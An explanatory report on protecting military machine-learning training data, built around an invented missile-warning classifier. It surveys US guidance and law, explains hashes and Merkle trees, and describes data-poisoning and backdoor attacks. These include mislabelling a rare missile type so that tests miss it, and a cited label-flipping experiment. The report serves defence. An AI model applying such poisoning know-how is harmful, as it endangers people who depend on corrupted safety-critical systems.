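# Data provenance and lineage controls for military machine-learning training data

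## Military training data and how it can be corrupted

Data provenance and lineage controls are the records, checks and approval rules that let an organisation establish where data came from, what people and programs did to it, and who approved the result. In machine learning, they protect training data, the examples from which a model learns. Each example usually has a label, which is the answer attached to it, such as "launch" or "not a launch". The controls include cryptographic hashes (short values computed from data, which change if any bit of the data changes), digital signatures that show who approved a specific version of the data, and append-only logs that nobody can rewrite without detection. Lineage records trace each step from source to model, bills of materials list the datasets and models inside a product, and two-person rules require a second approval before anyone changes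 a label.

Machine learning needs provenance and lineage controls because a model's behaviour depends on its training data. A reviewer can in principle follow a conventional program from input to output, but a trained model's behaviour sits in its parameters, a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot turn into comprehensible rules by examining them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. Someone who alters the data can therefore alter the behaviour without touching any code that a reviewer would read. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partner agencies start from the same premise in *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet (hereafter the May 2025 guidance). Deliberately corrupting training data to change how the trained model behaves is called data poisoning.

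### The warning example

The warning example is an invented classifier that labels an infrared event, a heat source that a satellite tracks as it brightens, moves and fades, as "launch" or "not a launch". Its developer has 1,000,000 labelled records: 900,000 background events such as fires and gas flares, 98,000 simulated launches, and 2,000 recorded real launches. These numbers are also invented, to keep the arithmetic easy, but the proportions matter. Because real launches are rare, the developer relies on simulation, with 49 simulated launches for every real one. Real launches make up only 0.2% of the dataset.

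Little is publicly known about how close this is to reality. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, how any particular nation used AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control was not public knowledge in 2025. US early-warning systems detect and track possible launches with semi-automated technology and leave interpretation to human operators, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). Agahi also reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was seeking software to fuse satellite, radar and other sensor data on missile threats into alerts with confidence scores, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026).

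### From sensor to trained model

The classifier is a supervised model, which means that it learns from records with labels. The table follows the data through its making.

| Step | What happens in the warning example | Who can alter the data there |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A satellite sensor records an infrared event, or a simulator computes what a launch would look like | Sensor crews and maintainers, the simulator's programmers, anyone who can stage what the sensor sees |
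| Ingestion | The developer takes the records into its own storage | Whoever transmits or carries the files, authors of the import software, storage administrators |
| Labelling | Analysts label real events; the simulator labels its own output | Analysts, their supervisors, maintainers of the labelling tool |
| Cleaning | Engineers remove duplicates and faulty records and fill in missing values | Data engineers, authors of the cleaning scripts |
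| Augmentation | Scripts add varied copies of records, for example with extra noise | Authors of the augmentation scripts |
| Training | Software adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the labels | Training engineers, suppliers of code libraries and pre-trained models, administrators of the computers |
| Testing | Engineers compare outputs with labels on records withheld from training | Whoever selects the test records or can edit their labels |
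| Retraining | The developer adds new records and trains again | Everyone above, and operators whose corrections become labels |

The developer's own controls start to apply at ingestion. The NSA and its partners ask organisations that use third-party data to make sure that nobody has compromised it before it arrives and that nobody can compromise it afterwards. Protecting the data after it arrives means guarding the store against insiders as well as intruders. Checking it on arrival is harder, because the developer has to judge material that other people made. In the warning example, this means judging everything the satellite operator and the simulation contractor did before the files came in.

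Labelling deserves particular suspicion because, for a real event, the analyst's judgement may be the only evidence in the file of what the event was. Cleaning can also corrupt the data by deleting valid records. *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (US ODNI, 2022) includes removing rows that contain bad values and filling gaps by predetermined rules in data cleansing. A rule that discards events shorter than some number of seconds could remove every launch of one fast-burning missile without changing any label. Augmentation multiplies any corruption already in the data. If the developer makes twenty variants of each real launch to offset their rarity, one corrupted record becomes twenty-one.

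Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. The software feeds the model a record, the model returns a probability for each label, and a formula called the loss turns the probability *p* of the recorded label into a penalty, commonly −ln *p*. Suppose the model already gives a real launch a 0.99 probability of being a launch. If the record is labeled "launch", the loss is about 0.01 and the parameters hardly change. If it is mislabeled "not a launch", *p* is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, and the software makes a much larger change in the wrong direction. One such record among a million usually matters little, because thousands of similar records with correct labels offset the error. When there are few similar records, as with real launches in the warning example, there is little to offset it.

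Testing may not reveal the damage. Suppose engineers withhold a random tenth of the data for testing, or 100,000 records, of which about 200 are real launches. A classifier that misses all 200 and gets everything else right scores 99.8%. Competent engineers therefore report results for real launches separately, which helps unless the corruption happened before they withheld the test records. In that case the test labels are wrong in the same way, and a model that has learned the error passes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that "garbage in, garbage out" still applies to machine learning. People can recognise a bad output only if they have ground truth to compare it with.

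Each retraining creates new chances for corruption at every one of these steps. Developers have to add new records as missiles change and sensors age, so the NSA and its partners call for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. The Defense Innovation Unit complained, in the solicitation that Peck quotes, that existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current". The phrase may refer more to descriptions of missiles than to trained classifiers, but either reading implies a need for frequent updates.

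### Kinds of poisoning

The standard classification of these attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; hereafter the NIST taxonomy), published by the US standards institute, NIST. It distinguishes attackers by their aims, their knowledge and what they can control, and lists six capabilities under control. An attacker with training data control can insert or modify some of the training records. Source code control lets the attacker change the learning software, including third-party libraries and the random number generator. Model control lets the attacker change the model's parameters. Testing data control lets the attacker change the inputs that the finished model receives, and query access only lets the attacker submit inputs and read the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, and specifies whether the attacker can set the labels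 of the poisoned records or must accept labels that somebody else assigns.

The attack classes are named by different criteria. Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning differ in their effect on the model, while clean-label poisoning is defined by the label restriction and model poisoning by what the attacker changes. A single attack can therefore be both clean-label and backdoor.

Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs until it is unusable. In an early research example, experimenters wrote spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and the filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail. In the warning example, an insider could cause similar damage by labeling background events as launches in bulk, so that the finished classifier raises alarms over gas flares. Vassilev and colleagues note that crude label changes may need a large share of the data to do this,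 and that ordinary performance measures usually reveal the damage. Even one percent of the warning dataset is 10,000 records. The attack is therefore hard to hide, but an attacker who only wants to delay or discredit the system might not mind discovery.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs without affecting its general performance. The attacker in the warning example might care about only one missile type, which accounts for, say, 40 of the 2,000 real launches. If all 40 are labelled "not a launch", the attacker has altered 0.004% of the dataset, and a random test set holds about four of them. Whether the attack works depends on the simulated launches. Several hundred good, correctly labelled simulations of the same missile would counteract the false labels, but a missile that the simulator portrays badly would not have this protection. Researchers have also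 built attacks on whole subpopulations of the data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the number of poisoned records these attacks need is small and grows with the size of the subpopulation, which favours attackers who target rare cases.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters or supplies records but does not control their labels, which look correct. The NIST taxonomy's example is malware classification, where anyone may submit a file to a shared platform and antivirus software assigns the label. The warning example could be attacked similarly in two ways. A simulation contractor could deliver launches that are all honestly labelled "launch" but whose heat signatures someone has subtly distorted. Or a foreign state that knows satellites are watching could stage events for them to record, which analysts would label correctly and which would then enter the dataset. The second attack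 is speculative, because nearly all published targeted clean-label attacks have been tested only on image datasets, where experimenters could tune the poisoned images very precisely. A state staging events for a distant sensor would have far less precision.

A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. In the first such attack, *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. In the warning example, a few training records would pair some feature of the infrared signal with the label "not a launch", and the classifier would later dismiss a real launch that showed the feature. This requires more of the attacker than other poisoning does, because the pattern must also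 reach the sensor on the day. Physical objects can serve as the pattern, and Wenger and colleagues used sunglasses and earrings to poison face recognition systems. The classifier behaves normally until the pattern appears, so a test on ordinary records does not reveal the backdoor.

Model poisoning bypasses the training data. The attacker changes the model's parameters or hides malicious code in a component from a supplier. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates the randomness used in training to lower accuracy on chosen classes. A developer who starts the warning classifier from somebody else's pre-trained model is exposed to model poisoning, so the classifier could fail even if all 1,000,000 records are genuine, correctly labelled and unaltered.

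### Attacks outside the laboratory

Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning attacks as difficult to mount in the real world because they require some control over the training process, but they give three documented cases. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that updated itself from its conversations, on Twitter. Users poisoned it in under 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would pass. The third case comes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware, began to misclassify that family.

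None of the three was a military system, and all three kept learning from public input after release. Vassilev and colleagues emphasize that the attackers acted after the first release because they could count on further updates. Attackers could also count on updates to a warning classifier if its developer retrains it on new events, though it would not take submissions from strangers. Vassilev and colleagues also describe research on detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators retrain these detectors on recent plant data as conditions drift, and an attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

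*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, is less reassuring about the difficulty. It argues that poisoning often has a lower barrier to entry than conventional cyber operations, since an attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. This is clearly right for data scraped from the web, and the NSA and its partners put the cost of poisoning one such dataset at about $60. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different routes for poisoning. An attacker can corrupt scraped data by buying an expired web domain, but can't alter a satellite archive that way. In the warning example, the plausible attackers are therefore an insider, a supplier, or an intruder who has already broken into the network. Hershkovitz includes insiders and annotation pipelines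 among the routes for poisoning.

The short list of known cases is weak evidence of safety. All three happened in commercial services open to the public, where the effects were easy to see. A government that found poisoned data in a weapons programme would have reasons to keep quiet, and Hershkovitz points out that a manipulation may stay dormant until a crisis or a specific trigger. It is unknown how often anyone has tried to poison a military dataset.

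### Four questions about a record

The warning dataset stores each of its 2,000 real launches as a file with a heat signature and the label "launch". A person deciding whether to trust one of these files could ask four questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the next.

Data counts as unchanged if the bits in the file have stayed the same since a stated moment, usually ingestion. This does not rule out earlier errors. If a satellite operator's software garbled the signal before delivery, the developer could store the garbled version for twenty years without changing it.

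Data is authentic if it comes from the person or device named as its source. It also matters who approved the label. A named analyst may have approved the label "launch", for example, but analysts make mistakes, and some can be bribed or have their accounts stolen.

A dataset's history includes which sensor recorded the data, which calibration and cleaning script were used, and how many augmented copies were made. Provenance is the account of where data came from and who has held it, and lineage is the record of every step that turned source data into a particular dataset and then a particular model. An accident in November 1979 shows why this history matters. Someone inadvertently loaded a training tape into an operational US nuclear command computer, and a false alarm followed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* explains that a realistic training tape contains the sensor data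 that a real attack would produce. Someone examining only the data therefore could not have told the difference without knowing where it came from. The developer of the warning classifier, who stores 98,000 simulated launches beside 2,000 real ones, also needs to know where the data came from.

A record of who created a file and how it has changed does not establish whether its contents are true, such as whether a missile really launched or whether a simulated launch resembles the missile it represents. If a tired analyst labels a launch "not a launch" on the first pass and nobody alters the file afterward, the label is false even though the file has a known author and a complete history. The NSA and its partners acknowledge this limit for content credentials, which are signed statements of origin attached to media files: this metadata alone does not let anyone determine whether the content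 is "true".

Official definitions tend to run together the questions of who vouches for data, how it was made, whether it is true, and whether anyone has changed it. The May 2025 guidance takes its definition of data integrity from the intelligence community's lexicon, where ODNI defines integrity as how far data can be trusted, based on its provenance, pedigree, lineage, and compliance with the rules for how it relates to other data. Provenance concerns who vouches for the data, and lineage concerns how it was made. Pedigree describes the processing steps and the assessment of the data's quality, including its accuracy, which comes close to the question of truth. The definition narrows to whether anyone has changed the data unexpectedly only in a second sentence, about data in movement. Accuracy, the closeness of a value to the real thing it describes, has a separate entry.

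A broad definition of integrity may be convenient for an agency managing large holdings, but it makes controls harder to judge. A tool that addresses only the first of the four questions can be called an "integrity" measure and be credited with addressing the other three. From here on, this report uses "integrity" in the narrow sense that nobody has changed the data without authorisation since a stated moment.

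## What governments have proposed and what is binding

Most of what governments have published about protecting training data is advice. But in December 2025, the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for AI suppliers, including rules on data poisoning. No such rules had appeared publicly by early December 2026. For now, the company building the warning classifier has to work from two advisory documents, a general Pentagon rule that every computer system needs a security authorisation, and the terms of its contract.

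### The May 2025 guidance

The NSA's AI Security Center, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the May 2025 guidance for organisations that use AI in their daily work. They specifically mention the defence industrial base (the companies that supply the military), owners of national security systems, federal civilian agencies, and operators of critical infrastructure. A company building the warning classifier belongs to the defence industrial base, and the command that runs the classifier would own a national security system.

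The agencies sort the risks into three areas. The data supply chain covers bad data that comes from third parties or gets into poorly protected storage. Maliciously modified data covers poisoning, but the agencies also include statistical bias, missing metadata and accidental duplicates in this category. Data drift is the gradual change in a deployed system's inputs until they no longer resemble its training data, as might happen when a satellite's sensor ages.

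Their ten recommended practices are:

1. Use reliable sources and track where data came from.
2. Check that data has not changed in storage or transit.
3. Use digital signatures to authenticate revisions.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access to match.
6. Encrypt data at rest, in transit and during processing.
7. Keep data on certified storage devices.
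8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking personal details, where practical.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Repeat risk assessments throughout the system's life.

Of the ten practices, sourcing, integrity checks and signatures deal directly with where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. Encryption, masking and secure erasure mainly stop outsiders from reading data. A spy who reads the warning dataset learns something useful, but reading it does not stop the classifier from working. The agencies recommend that whoever changes a record sign the change, but the ten practices do not include two-person approval or a bill of materials.

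All of this is advice, which the agencies call "recommended practical steps" and do not back with inspections or penalties. They concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering poisoned material out of the very large datasets used to train general-purpose models, and they call this filtering a best-effort endeavour.

The agencies recommend software that finds and removes statistically unusual records before training. In the warning dataset, a launch of a rare missile may be the most unusual record, so a careless filter could delete data needed to train the classifier. The agencies also suggest outnumbering poisoned records with varied copies of existing ones, but this requires the developer to know which records are clean, and a developer who knew that would not need the copies.

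Their test for telling an attack from ordinary drift is even weaker. They say that slow changes in performance probably mean drift and abrupt ones probably mean that someone is trying to compromise the model, because attackers usually want quick and large effects. That may hold for availability poisoning, but an attacker who mislabels 40 launches of one missile type wants no visible effect until that missile is launched.

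### The Pentagon's own guide

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, has separate advice for its own systems. In July 2025 its chief information officer published the second version of the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), which explicitly describes attacks on labels. Someone with access to the training environment may add records, change the labels or inputs of existing ones, or alter the learning process. The guide calls all of these "model poisoning", a term the NIST taxonomy uses only for attacks on the model itself.

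For each stage of a system's life, the guide lists security controls that teams should consider, taken from the standard catalogue for US national security systems. The controls for AI models include provenance (SR-4), integrity checks (SI-7), cryptographic protection of audit logs (AU-9(3)), evidence that a particular person took a particular action (AU-10), and dual authorisation for changes (CM-5(4)). This Pentagon guide therefore already includes versions of nearly every control in the warning developer's toolkit.

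The relevant controls are easy to miss in the guide's tables, which fill about fifteen pages and also cover wireless access and emergency power shutoff. Dual authorisation is one row, under restrictions on who may change a system, and the row does not mention labels. It would apply to correcting a label from "launch" to "not a launch" only if the system owner decided that this counts as a change to the system. The guide also lists seven groups responsible for security in model development, from data engineers to lawyers, but the list does not include the analysts who assign labels.

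The DoD calls the contents "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets system owners select the controls they find appropriate and feasible. Under DoDI 8510.01, a binding department instruction on risk management, no system may operate unless a designated official has authorised it. A 2023 memorandum also requires every part of the department to choose its controls from the standard catalogue. Owners may depart from the expected set if they document the departure and the official accepts the risk, so a warning system without signed training data could still comply fully with department policy.

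The computers and software that host a model need an authorisation, but the model does not need its own. Their authorisation file includes evidence about who supplied the model, how it was trained, and what scans and tests found. According to the guide, the official who reads the file is not responsible for the model's performance, though performance figures should inform the decision. Corrupted labels are hard to place in this division between security and performance, because they result from a security failure but people would eventually notice them as a classifier that misses launches.

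### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. The version for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, contains two sections on AI security. The first, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address threats specific to machine learning, such as model tampering, data leakage, supply chain attacks and several ways of manipulating or copying a finished model. The section's examples don't include data poisoning, but the list is open-ended, and the policy must also set standards for protecting systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which would plausibly cover a mislabelled dataset.

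In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, the U.S. Congress (2025) ordered a framework of security standards for AI that the Pentagon buys. The framework covers insider threats, tampering, theft, and supply-chain risks, explicitly including data poisoning. A Congressional Research Service summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), places data poisoning in section 1512 instead, but the statutory text does not support that.

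Section 1513 has more force than the policy because it reaches suppliers. The Secretary must amend the defence procurement rules, "or take other similar action", to require contractors to follow the framework's best practices. The definition of covered technology includes "data used in the development of such system", which would cover every record in the warning dataset.

The definition of a covered supplier is narrower. It covers anyone who has a contract or other agreement with the department and who develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology. If the classifier's developer hires a simulation company as a subcontractor to produce nearly all the launch records, the text does not directly cover that company, because it has no agreement with the department. The eventual rule could close this gap by requiring contractors to pass their duties down to subcontractors, as defence procurement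 clauses often do. Government analysts who label the real events are not contractors either, so they would come under the department-wide policy.

It is also unclear how demanding the rules would be for a warning classifier. Congress told the Pentagon to give priority to the most highly capable AI systems, the ones of greatest interest to cyber attackers. This seems to describe large general-purpose models, whereas a warning classifier does a single job. But the law also calls for security in proportion to the harm from theft or tampering, and by that measure a missile-warning system should rank near the top. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Hashing a million files takes very little time, whereas having a second analyst check every label takes a great deal, so this requirement will probably favour hashes regardless of how much each control contributes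 to security.

One provision in the same act already restricts the origin of AI systems, though not of data. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from developers in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, with case-by-case waivers. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write security guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Under section 1533, a separate team must draw up a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements.

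### What had followed by December 2026

The 180-day deadline for the policy passed on 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. The law only required the Pentagon to update Congress on its progress by 16 June. A report on the department's existing AI security practices was due on 31 August.

Searches up to early December 2026 found neither a published policy nor a published framework. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, since some of its risk-management guidance is on websites that require a military access card. A July opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Binders won’t stop bullets*, noted that the June deadline had passed and treated the framework's content as an open question.

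The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), through which defence companies show that they protect government information, has meanwhile lost momentum. Congress asked for the AI framework to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible". That wording leaves the Pentagon some discretion, although Crowell & Moring read it as a firm instruction to put the framework into CMMC.

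On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the programme's second phase, which was due to begin on 10 November. Companies still assess themselves, and the older contract clause requiring them to safeguard defence information still applies. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that a companion memorandum directed contracting officers to remove the requirements for outside and government-led certification from solicitations. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department was still reviewing contractors' comments in September. Self-assessment is a weak safeguard for training data in particular, because a company's own staff are among the people who could corrupt the data.

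Even in full operation, CMMC would be poorly suited to rules about poisoned data. Its two current levels set 15 security requirements for protecting unreleased contract information and 110 for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. These requirements are mostly meant to keep information from leaking. Some, such as limits on who can open a file, would also help against tampering, but a company could meet them all and still train on mislabelled launches. Warning data may also be classified, in which case CMMC would not cover it.

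The programme's history also suggests that binding rules could take years. It began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020, passed in December 2019, and its first phase started in November 2025. If the AI framework took as long to reach contracts, its rules would become binding in late 2031. This is only one precedent, and the new framework can borrow existing standards, but the Pentagon is now reforming the programme that the framework would build on.

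Binding rules might come sooner from the Committee on National Security Systems, which makes rules for national security systems, including warning systems. In June 2026 President Trump directed the committee and the White House budget office to issue a policy on governing AI in such systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The same order rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Another order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, sets out cybersecurity governance for these systems and the role of the NSA's director as their National Manager. If a committee policy addressed training data, it would apply to the warning system regardless of who built it.

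The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts rapid development first, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had 378 reported uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO recommended that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations, which suggests that the recommendations alone had not been enough.

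According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the defence act for fiscal 2027 had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to it by its bill number, so it had probably not yet become law. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models quickly. Those provisions may since have been changed or dropped. If the reporting programme survives and covers training data, a developer who found corrupted records from a shared simulator would have somewhere to report them.

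### Which controls are compulsory

The May 2025 guidance is also official advice in Australia, New Zealand and the UK because their agencies helped write it, but it does not bind their armed forces. British developers, for example, would find their compulsory requirements in the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, JSP 936. The table covers only the United States and does not show what NATO, Australia, China or Russia require of their developers.

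| Control | Status for training data, December 2026 | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Recommended | NSA and partners; the DoD lists general integrity checks |
| Digital signature | Recommended | NSA and partners; the DoD lists evidence of who took an action |
| Append-only log | Recommended | NSA and partners; the DoD lists cryptographic protection for audit logs, which need not be append-only |
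| Lineage record | Recommended, without a fixed format | NSA and partners advise logging the path data takes; the DoD lists provenance |
| Bill of materials | Recommended for software; only proposed for datasets | The DoD asks for a software bill with each model; the US Army and the G7 have worked on versions for AI |
| Two-person approval of label changes | No official recommendation found for labels | The DoD lists dual authorisation for changes to a system |

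We found no US rule that requires any of the six controls specifically for training data, but general versions of some can become compulsory for a particular system. System owners must rate how much damage a loss of integrity would do, and a high rating brings a longer list of expected controls. A warning system should rate very high. The owner's decision on whether to include the developer's data store in what needs authorising determines whether the training data gets the same protection as the live system.

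A contract can also make any of the six binding immediately. The DoD advises its buyers to include cybersecurity standards in contracts, and section 1513 does not require them to wait for the framework. The office buying the warning classifier could require its developer to deliver a signed list of hashes with every batch of simulated launches, and to have a second analyst approve any change to the 2,000 real ones. Another office could buy a different classifier trained on the same simulations without requiring either control.

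## Cryptographic hashes: has the data changed?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-384, for example, produces 384 bits whether the input is one heat signature or the whole warning dataset. The same input always gives the same hash, so a developer can hash every record at ingestion, keep the hashes, and hash the records again before training. If a record's two hashes differ, the record has changed.

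### What a hash guarantees

Matching hashes do not strictly prove that two files are identical, because there are far more possible files than possible hashes and some files must share one. Hashes protect data because such files are hard to find, a difficulty that NIST's *Hash Functions* page breaks down into separate properties. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find another file with the same hash as a given file. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. Preimage resistance, the difficulty of working back from a hash to a file, matters more for passwords than for training data.

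In their university lecture slides *Computer Security*, Jacobs and Daemen (2017) illustrate second-preimage resistance with a contract. Alice and Bob agree on a price of 300,000 euros, and a notary files a signed paper with the contract's hash. If Bob can write another contract with the same hash but a price of 500,000 euros, the notary's paper supports the false contract too. To escape notice, an intruder in the warning developer's storage would likewise need a distorted heat signature whose hash equals that of the stored launch.

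Collisions matter when the attacker also makes the original file. Suppose a programmer at the simulation contractor prepares two files of simulated launches with the same hash, one accurate and one distorted. The developer inspects the accurate file and records its hash. If someone later swaps in the distorted file, it will still pass every hash check.

Finding two files with the same hash, called a collision, takes far less work than matching a given file, because each new attempt can match any earlier one. NIST measures this work in bits, where *n* bits means roughly 2ⁿ attempts. For SHA-256, a collision takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. Matching a given one-megabyte file takes about 2²⁴² attempts. SHA-1 offers less than 80 bits against collisions but still about 146 against matching that file, so a developer who used it would have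 some protection from an intruder but too little from a dishonest contractor. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011.

"Infeasible" is a judgement about known methods, and it can change as researchers find new attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find attacks on a signature scheme and a weakened cipher, though neither is a hash function and no system in use is affected. The developer should record which function produced each hash, so that it can rehash the data with a stronger one while the old hashes are still reliable.

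### Why a checksum is not enough

The NSA and its partners recommend using "checksums and cryptographic hashes" together to detect alteration and tampering. A checksum is also a short value computed from a file, but it is designed to catch accidental changes, such as those caused by a failing disk or a noisy link. The simplest kind adds up the numbers in the file. If three brightness readings are 17, 42 and 90, the checksum is 149. A fault that turns 90 into 91 changes the checksum to 150, which reveals the error. But an attacker who wants to make a launch's brightness curve look flatter can change the readings to 17, 54 and 78, which also add up to 149.

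Better checksums mix the data more thoroughly, but an attacker can still defeat them. The common CRC-32 checksum has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and its arithmetic is simple enough that an attacker can calculate four bytes that restore the original value after any change. A developer who used checksums instead of cryptographic hashes would detect corruption from failing disks but could miss deliberate tampering.

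### Hashing the label with the record

A hash covers only the bytes that go into it. Suppose the warning developer stores heat signatures as files, keeps the labels in a separate table, and hashes only the files. If an insider changes one label in the table from "launch" to "not a launch", all 1,000,000 hashes will still match.

LAION-5B is a list of about five billion web addresses of images, each with a caption that serves as a label. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that its maintainers had published hashes of the addresses and captions but not of the images. Anyone could check that a caption was unchanged, but the hashes could not reveal whether its image had been replaced.

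The remedy is to hash the record and then hash the result together with the record's identifier and label:

leaf = H(identifier ‖ label ‖ H(record))

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The identifier is included because other tables, such as one listing missile types, refer to records by number. Without it, someone could renumber two events and attach one event's details to the other. Each field also needs a fixed length. Otherwise identifier 12 with label 30 and identifier 123 with label 0 both become "1230" and produce the same leaf.

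### Building a Merkle tree

The developer could store all 1,000,000 leaf hashes as a list, but with SHA-384 that is 48 megabytes to guard. A single hash of the whole dataset is easier to guard, but it gives no clue about which record changed. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, provides a single value to guard and a way to find the altered record. The developer builds it in four steps:

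1. Compute a leaf for each record with the formula above. The warning example has 1,000,000 leaves.
2. Take the leaves in order, two at a time, and hash each pair into a parent: parent = H(left ‖ right). This gives 500,000 parents.
3. Pair and hash the parents in the same way, giving 250,000 values, then 125,000, and so on. If a level has an odd number of values, as first happens at 15,625, add a filler to complete the last pair.
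4. Stop when one value remains. This is the root.

The tree needs 20 levels above the leaves to cover a million records, because 19 levels can cover only 524,288. Building these levels takes about a million short hash computations, in addition to two million for the records and leaves. Careful implementations also put one marker byte in front of leaves and a different one in front of parents, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a record.

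The tree also lets the developer prove that one record belongs to the dataset without handing over the rest. The proof consists of the record, its identifier and label, and the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels. The checker computes the leaf, hashes it together with its neighbour, repeats this up the tree, and compares the result with the root. The 20 hashes of 48 bytes come to 960 bytes, and doubling the dataset would add 48 more. An accident investigator could use such a proof to confirm that a disputed launch was in the training data without receiving the other 999,999 records, many of which might be classified.

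Suppose leaf 700,001 stands for a real launch, and an insider changes its label to "not a launch". The hash of the heat signature stays the same, but the leaf changes completely because it includes the label. Leaf 700,001 pairs with leaf 700,002, so their parent, number 350,001 on the next level, also changes, as does number 175,001 on the level above, and so on up to the root. In all, 21 of the tree's roughly two million values change. When the training software next rebuilds the tree, its root does not match the reference, and the software stops before it loads any data.

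To find the altered record, the software compares the new tree with a stored copy of the old one. It starts at the root and follows the branch that differs, reaching leaf 700,001 after 20 steps. The stored copy can stay on an ordinary disk because anyone can check it against the root. In this case the developer can also recover the original label, because the label has only two possible values and only "launch" reproduces the old leaf.

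A mismatch can result from a legitimate change, such as an analyst correcting a mistake, and every new batch of events also produces a new root. Someone with authority therefore has to approve each root, for instance with a digital signature.

### Forty-eight mislabelled trucks

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested how much harm a few flipped labels can do to a classifier of sensor data and proposed a Merkle tree as a defence. The experiment used MELAUDIS, a dataset of microphone recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, with about 9,600 clips of single vehicles in six classes. Cars make up 84.4% of the clips, and trucks only 2.7%, or about 260. Dahme turned each clip into a spectrogram, an image of the strength of each sound frequency over time, and trained a small neural network on the spectrograms. With correct labels, the network classified 87.6% of the test clips correctly.

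Dahme then relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars and left the sound unchanged. Across three training runs, the poisoned networks mistook an average of 95.7% of the test trucks for cars, compared with about 0% before. Overall accuracy was still 87.6%. With 96 labels flipped, the networks mistook 94.9% of the test trucks for cars, and overall accuracy was 87.4%. With 192 flipped, the figures were 95.7% and 86.4%.

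Overall accuracy hides such failures because the affected class is rare. A warning classifier could miss every real launch and still score 99.8%, and misclassifying every truck lowers accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, the trucks' share of the clips. Dahme notes that separate results for each class would expose the flipped labels, though only after the developer had trained on them.

The 0.5% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was. The training set had only about 182 trucks, so Dahme mislabelled about 26% of them. The same share of the 2,000 real launches would be 520 records, and the 98,000 simulated launches might still teach the classifier what a launch looks like. The largest test flips 192 truck labels, which is more than the 182 trucks the training set supposedly had.

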